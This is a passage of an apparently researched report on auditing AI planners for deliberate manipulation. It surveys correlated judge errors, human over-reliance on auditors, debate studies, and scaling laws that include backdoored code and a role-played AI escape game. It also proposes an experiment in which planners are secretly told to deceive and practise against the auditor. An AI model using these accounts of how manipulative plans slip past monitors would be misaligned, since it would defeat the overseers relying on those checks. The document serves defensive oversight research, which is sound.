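When faults are rare, most of the auditor's flags can be wrong even if it keeps every correct finding. Suppose 1% of 10,000 plans are manipulative, and the auditor has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, roughly the rates Hall and Thompson measured for sandbagging. It catches 80 of the 100 manipulative plans and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of its 575 flags, about one in seven, are correct.

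A flag is still informative, because it raises the probability that a plan is manipulative from 1% to 14%. If the plan isn't flagged, that probability falls to 0.2%.

The hospitals can improve precision by running a second check on the flagged plans. With the same error rates, each independent flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by $0.80/0.05 = 16$. The odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99 after one flag and 256:99 after two, which is a probability of 72%. Recall falls, because the second check clears 16 of the 80 manipulative plans that the first one caught.

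This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If each check flags a share $p$ of some group of plans, and their flags within that group have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both flag is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the models' errors. The third row of the table applies that correlation separately to the sound plans and the manipulative ones.

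| Second check on the flagged plans | Manipulative plans still flagged | Sound plans still flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Independent errors | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Errors correlated at 0.39 | 70 | 208 | 25% |
| Identical errors | 80 | 495 | 14% |

Adding more models wouldn't solve this. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

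$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For Kohli's nine models that is about 2.2, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

Kohli's models are no longer the strongest, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weights judges, which together gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The average error correlation between different models was 0.24. For two judges that differed only in their random training seed, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, so a second copy of the auditor would probably be a worse check than a model from another company.

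A second check is likely to be more independent if it uses a different method than if it uses a different model. After a model flags a plan for a decoy, the second check could be the framing test on human readers, or a person comparing the plan with the contracts. Whoever does the second check shouldn't see the first verdict. Human checks can fail together too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions a court case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented precedents nor the trial court caught them. The court relied on them in an order that was later overturned on appeal.

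### Setting the threshold

Most auditors can report a score as well as a verdict, and the hospitals can choose how high the score must be before they investigate. A lower threshold catches more manipulative plans but also sends more of the sound ones for checking. For the same 10,000 plans, an auditor might offer these three settings. The figures are invented, except for the middle row's error rates.

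| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Manipulative plans missed | Plans to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 40 | 159 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 20 | 575 |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 5 | 2,075 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 20 more manipulative plans but requires 416 more checks, or about 21 per extra plan caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches another 15 but requires 1,500 more checks, or 100 per extra plan. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three if catching a manipulative plan is worth between 21 and 100 checks. If it is worth more than that, the low threshold is better.

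Suppose checking a flag costs 20,000 and a missed fault leads hospitals to waste 4 million, the amount the managers would waste if they bought plan A and it was no better than plan C. A miss then costs as much as 200 checks. Checks and misses together would cost about 163 million at the high threshold, 92 million at the middle one and 62 million at the low one. Checking all 10,000 plans would cost 200 million.

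For a single plan, the rule is to investigate when

$$p \times (\text{cost of a miss}) > \text{cost of a check}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the plan is faulty. Here that means investigating whenever $p$ is above 0.5%. Without an auditor, every plan would qualify, because each has a 1% chance of being manipulative. With the auditor at its middle threshold, the managers can skip the unflagged plans and investigate the flagged ones, even though six flags out of seven are wrong.

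The calculation depends on how common manipulation is, which the hospitals won't know at first. They can estimate it by fully checking a random sample of plans, including unflagged ones. If they check only flagged plans, they won't find out what the auditor misses. They should also use different thresholds for different faults, because checking for a shared cloud provider may take one email, while a framing test may need hundreds of readers.

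### Ignoring the auditor or trusting it too much

The low threshold is cheapest only if reviewers do all 2,075 checks properly, even though 95% of the checks will find nothing wrong. If tired reviewers gave proper attention to only a random two-thirds of those flags, they would catch about 63 manipulative plans, fewer than the 80 they would catch by checking every flag at the middle threshold.

It is hard to predict how managers would react to so many false alarms. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites evidence for opposite reactions. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people may stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, while Shaw and Nave reported in 2026 that people may keep copying an assistant despite its errors.

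*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) provides more direct evidence of over-trust. In the study, people judged AI outputs that had known right answers, with and without help from an AI system. According to Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, the researchers came from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, and 416 people made 35,613 judgements. The table shows the accuracy of their combined verdicts without help, then with it, for two methods of assistance.

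| What people judged | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions that the assisting model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% → 81.2% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better when the model was right and much worse when it was wrong. In the last row, which is the most relevant to plan audits, people got better at recognising safe plans but let more unsafe ones through. These comparisons between conditions don't prove that the assistance caused the difference. The size of the drop is still a reason for hospitals to measure separately how their managers do when the auditor is wrong.

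The first method gave people a ranked list of candidate answers. When the top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one test and 16% on another. Managers may also focus on the first finding in an audit, so the auditor should put the findings with the most serious consequences first.

People can also rely too heavily on a bare number. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity, because people anchored on the number. If the managers write down their own concerns before they open the audit, they will at least have a record of what they thought without it. The auditor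 should then give its confidence alongside the evidence and the limits of its checks.

The hospitals would probably do better with a reviewer who understands emergency departments than with one who uses AI tools every day. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI coding agents on tasks that included defects with no obvious symptoms. They resolved 27.8% of these defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. People who rated themselves better at the programming language tended to oversee the agents more effectively, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

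*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and ensuring that overruling it doesn't harm their careers. The hospitals could continue this training during real audits. With the managers' agreement, someone could occasionally add a false finding to an audit, or remove a true one, and reveal the change before the board commits any money. If managers often accept the false findings or fail to notice the missing ones, they are relying on the auditor too much. If they dismiss true findings without checking the evidence, the threshold for reporting findings may be too low, giving them more than they have time to check.

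## Evidence on auditing more capable planners

The hospitals may end up with a planner that is more capable than their auditor, for example if they buy the newest planner but keep an older auditor because they have measured its error rates. A stronger planner is harder to audit because it makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the faults that remain tend to be subtler, and because it can defend a bad plan more convincingly.

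However, the auditor still needs to find only one serious fault that the managers can check, and some faults are just as easy to check when a more capable model wrote the plan. For example, if two contracts name the same cloud provider, the auditor can quote both.

But this advantage shrinks as plans improve. Suppose a weak planner leaves ten serious faults in a plan and the auditor has an independent 40% chance of finding each one. The auditor then has a 99% chance of finding at least one fault. If a stronger planner leaves three faults and the auditor has a 15% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one falls to 39%.

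In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models' summaries were harder to criticise. People found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries and over 30% of the best models' summaries. Some of those summaries may have been good, but larger models' work was also harder for other models to criticise even when people had already found a flaw in it. But as models grew, their ability to criticise their own work improved faster than the work became harder to criticise. That is encouraging only if the auditor improves along with the planner. The researchers doubted that the trend was fundamental, and didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

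### Scaling laws from four games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the capability gap between an overseer and its opponent affects oversight. They had language models play four games in which the overseer tries to catch or stop the opponent.

| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Works out with other villagers which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
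| Debate | Picks the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a hidden malfunction that the opponent put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The researchers first had the models play both roles against one another and recorded who won. They then converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

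$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. They compared each model's rating in the game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once extra capability stops helping.

The percentages in the table are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed 51% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gave the best overall chance. That chance generally fell as the gap between the first overseer and the final opponent grew.

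Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates from the fitted lines, assuming that skill doesn't level off, and didn't observe them directly. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing. It looks much better than the rates for the other games mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

Backdoor Code is the most similar to a plan with a deliberate fault. As models became more capable, their ratings rose faster as attackers than as reviewers, because stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked. Stronger attackers were no better at hiding working backdoors from the reviewer. This is mildly encouraging for auditors, though the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

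In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped the overseer but made little difference to the opponent, so the effect of a capability gap depends on the task. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing oversight tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra capability than its opponent does. Making the planner hand over its search log and contracts may give the auditor such a starting advantage, but the experiments didn't cover plans. The researchers also didn't train the overseers, and they prompted the opponents to be deceptive.

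### Adding a critic to help a weaker judge

Two 2024 studies of debate had mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Hospital managers fall between these two cases because they can read every contract but may not have time to.

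In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested how much a critic helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model solved a problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the strong model defended its solution and there was no critic. None of the models had special training for these roles. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

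The main measure was macro-F1. For one type of verdict, such as "wrong", let $TP$ be the number of times the judge gave it correctly, $FP$ the number of times it gave it incorrectly, and $FN$ the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts. Like the Matthews correlation coefficient, it is low for a judge that accepts everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, such a judge has a macro-F1 of 0.378. The auditor in the invented 200-plan test has a macro-F1 of about 0.82.

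The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points over consultancy in three of the five model pairings, and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three pairings, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as they did without the critic. One of the 14-point gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because that prompt raised the judge's score without a critic.

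In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) updated the results in June and added maths problems. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 for each type of material the judge read.

| Task | Strong model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
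| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

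Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows by the researchers' tests. But hospital managers could read the plan themselves, so the "solution only" column is the better baseline for an audit. Compared with that baseline, full debate scored 5 to 19 points higher in four rows and about the same or lower in the other four. With gpt-oss on maths, the proposer's defence seems to have misled the judge, and the critic only reversed that effect.

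Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited in the May study, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. This suggests one good critique may be enough, but these judges already had all the information. A hospital planner's reply could include a contract the auditor hasn't seen.

**When a critic helps.** Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. They treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was about as good a checker as the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B gave a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% of the time in a debate. In all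 five pairings, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone didn't predict whether a critic would help.

The June update makes the second condition less certain. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The researchers now think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check for themselves. Some of the drop could instead reflect difficulty, because a critic tends to be wrong on problems that are also harder for the judge. But if managers rubber-stamp an auditor's findings, their decisions can be no better than the auditor's, which is a serious problem when the planner is more capable than the auditor.

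A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 favours judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts, so debate might look better only because consultancy makes judges agree too often. Elasky and colleagues therefore calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions. Balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points in the three original pairings that benefited, so the choice of measure doesn't explain those gains. The reader also complained that a critic who may agree isn't really a debater. In an audit, being free to agree is an advantage, because the auditor should be able to report that a plan is sound.

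A bigger limitation for auditing is that the critic was as strong as the proposer, and only the judge was weaker. The study therefore supports using a strong auditor to help less capable managers, but doesn't test a weak auditor against a strong planner. The proposer's errors were also unintentional, and every solution had a known correct verdict.

### People and models as judges

The managers are people, and people may respond to a debate differently than a model does. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, then read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic.

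When two copies of the model argued for opposite statements, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one copy argued for a single statement and participants could question it, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

The improvement after debate is significant, but the percentages imply that the debate group had only about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80. The debate group started 10 points lower and finished 9 points higher, and groups this small could easily differ by 9 points by chance. With so few people, even 57.6% accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. The result is better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

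Combining independent votes helped more than discussion. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate analysis of people who discussed the debate together, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The managers could therefore vote separately on the audit's findings before meeting.

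The results for model judges were mixed.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew many of the answers, so they had much less room to improve than the people. The researchers also put false beliefs into the models' instructions to imitate people who hold such beliefs. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results aren't directly comparable with those for people, because a model that keeps an assigned belief may be following its instructions rather than failing to understand the argument.

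### When rhetoric sways the judge

A debate also gives a dishonest planner a chance to use rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style (anchoring, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length). That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from that of arguing for the truth.

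On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). The estimated effect was in this direction for all four styles of manipulation, but there were too few participants to show that any single style had an effect. The average may also overstate the effect of ordinary manipulative text, because the researchers kept a debate only if the manipulation had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way.

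People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four mysteries, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of this 22-point difference could come from two of them being easier rather than from speaking order.

Only 30% of participants given a manipulated debate identified the manipulative side. Those who identified it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. More careful readers may have done better on everything, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that pointing people to evidence would make them more accurate. Still, the result is consistent with giving managers a page of a contract instead of a long argument. It also means a persuasive auditor could mislead them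 as easily as a persuasive planner could.

### Shared blind spots

A test with randomly planted faults can overstate how useful an auditor will be, because in a real plan the planner has already removed the faults it could see. Suppose the planner and the auditor each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, the auditor catches 70% of the faults that the planner missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found for nine model judges, it catches only 43%. The auditor's recall across all faults is 70% in both cases.

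Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simply counting matching answers would be misleading, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The measure corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

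Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A value of zero means the models agree as often as independent ones would. The researchers use the probability each model gives to each answer, so two models that confidently choose different wrong answers don't count as agreeing.

The first experiment tested whether model judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model got 51% correct and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges preferred similar models, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An auditor similar to the planner might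 therefore approve the planner's mistakes because it would make the same ones.

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this continues, the hospitals will find it harder to get an independent auditor just as planners' faults become harder to spot. But Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and models may differ more when they write or criticise plans. The researchers also couldn't show that similarity caused the judges' preference.

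A weaker model can contain information that a stronger one lacks. In experiments, strong models trained on labels from weaker ones improved more when the two already made different mistakes before this training. This is a reason to choose an auditor for both its overall score and its differences from the planner.

A jury of models does not remove shared blind spots. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges of answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. If three judges of that quality made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The judges had seen a reference answer, so missing knowledge can't explain all of their shared mistakes. Some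 apparent mistakes may have been errors in the automatic marking, which would look like shared errors by the judges.

Letting the judges debate made them slightly less accurate. Debate among copies of Qwen3-4B, for example, was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a single copy. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident judge with the wrong verdict can persuade one that was right. Carro and colleagues similarly found that model judges tended to give in to the majority. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on seven-member panels of mixed models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of copies of one model. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not account for all of the improvement.

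### Which combinations remain untested

The studies differ in four ways that matter for plan auditing: whether the auditor is trained or only prompted, whether it is weaker than the planner or equally strong, whether the faults are accidental or deliberate, and whether the work has a checkable answer or is an open-ended plan.

| Study | Auditor | Strength compared with the planner | Faults | Work audited |
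|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Trained | Similar | Planted and honest | Mostly code |
| Critique-RL's hardest test | Trained | Weaker | Honest | Science questions |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Trained | Equal | Honest errors and judge hacking | Maths |
| Jiang and colleagues | Trained | Weaker | Deliberate manipulation | Short customer-service replies |
| Engels and colleagues (Backdoor Code) | Prompted | Weaker to stronger | Deliberate | Code |
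| Elasky and colleagues | Prompted | Equal | Honest | Code, logic and maths |
| Carro and colleagues | Prompted | Equal | Assigned false claims | Factual statements |

None of these studies tests a trained, weaker auditor against deliberate manipulation in an open-ended plan. Jiang and colleagues came closest, because their small trained detectors caught manipulation by much larger models. But each detector read a single reply about a choice between two options and didn't have to search contracts or find a missing option. The research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* were open-ended, but the grader had a list of requirements and nobody instructed the planner to deceive the grader.

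An auditor that does well on each feature separately may still do badly when they are combined. For instance, training may teach it to recognise familiar tricks, while a stronger planner invents new ones. Critique-RL's critic did much worse when it faced a stronger model and unfamiliar questions together.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

The experiment could use 200 planning problems about subjects such as hospital staffing, school transport and procurement. Each problem would come with contracts, data and a detailed simulator, but neither the planner nor the auditor could use the simulator. Experts would also draft options for each problem, so that the researchers could tell when the planner had left out a better one. The simulator would then score every option, so the researchers could judge answers to an open-ended task without assuming that only one plan is acceptable.

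A strong planner would write two versions of each plan, one from the managers' request alone and the other with additional secret instructions to steer the managers towards an inferior option that the researchers had picked at random. Both versions could contain honest mistakes, but only the second would contain deliberate manipulation. Comparing an auditor's results on the two versions would show whether it can detect manipulation or only ordinary errors.

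The researchers would randomly assign each judge to one of six conditions. In every condition, the judge would have the plan and its supporting files.

| Condition | What the judge also receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plan alone | Nothing | How well judges do without help |
| Consultancy | A further defence by the planner | Whether hearing more from the planner helps or misleads |
| Dummy audit | True but trivial findings of normal length | Whether any criticism makes judges more suspicious |
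| Untrained weak auditor | Its findings | What a weaker model can do with a prompt |
| Trained weak auditor | Its findings | What training adds |
| Untrained strong auditor | Findings from a copy of the planner | Whether equal capability works better than training |

The trained auditor would learn from matched sound and faulty plans that cover other subjects and come from a different planner. The researchers should also train auditors of at least three sizes on the same data. With only one size, they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the capability gap or from poor training.

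The main measure should be how much worse the judge's choice is than the best available option, according to the detailed simulator. In the hospital example, choosing plan A instead of plan D would cost an extra 3 million for 1.5 minutes that the managers value at about 1 million, a loss of about 2 million. An auditor that correctly reports many trivial faults would score well on precision without reducing this loss.

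Other measures would help explain the result:

- how much more often judges choose the secretly favoured option in the manipulative version than in the ordinary one
- the auditor's recall, precision and false-positive rate, with experts checking findings that nobody expected
- how often judges choose well when the auditor is wrong
- how long each decision takes.

The judges should include people with relevant experience, and each person should see only one version of a given plan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of judges who choose the best option, the experiment would need about 350 decisions per condition, or 2,100 in all. It would need more if several people judge the same plan, because their decisions won't be independent. It should also use many different plans, since results from only a few could depend on those particular plans.

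A second stage would let the planner adapt by writing ten versions of each manipulative plan and submitting one that a copy of the trained auditor had passed. If the auditor's recall is high in the first stage but falls sharply in the second, the auditor can catch a planner that doesn't know how the auditor works, but not one that can practise against it. Checking the submitted plans with a second auditor, which the planner couldn't practise against, would show whether the manipulation had become harder to detect in general.
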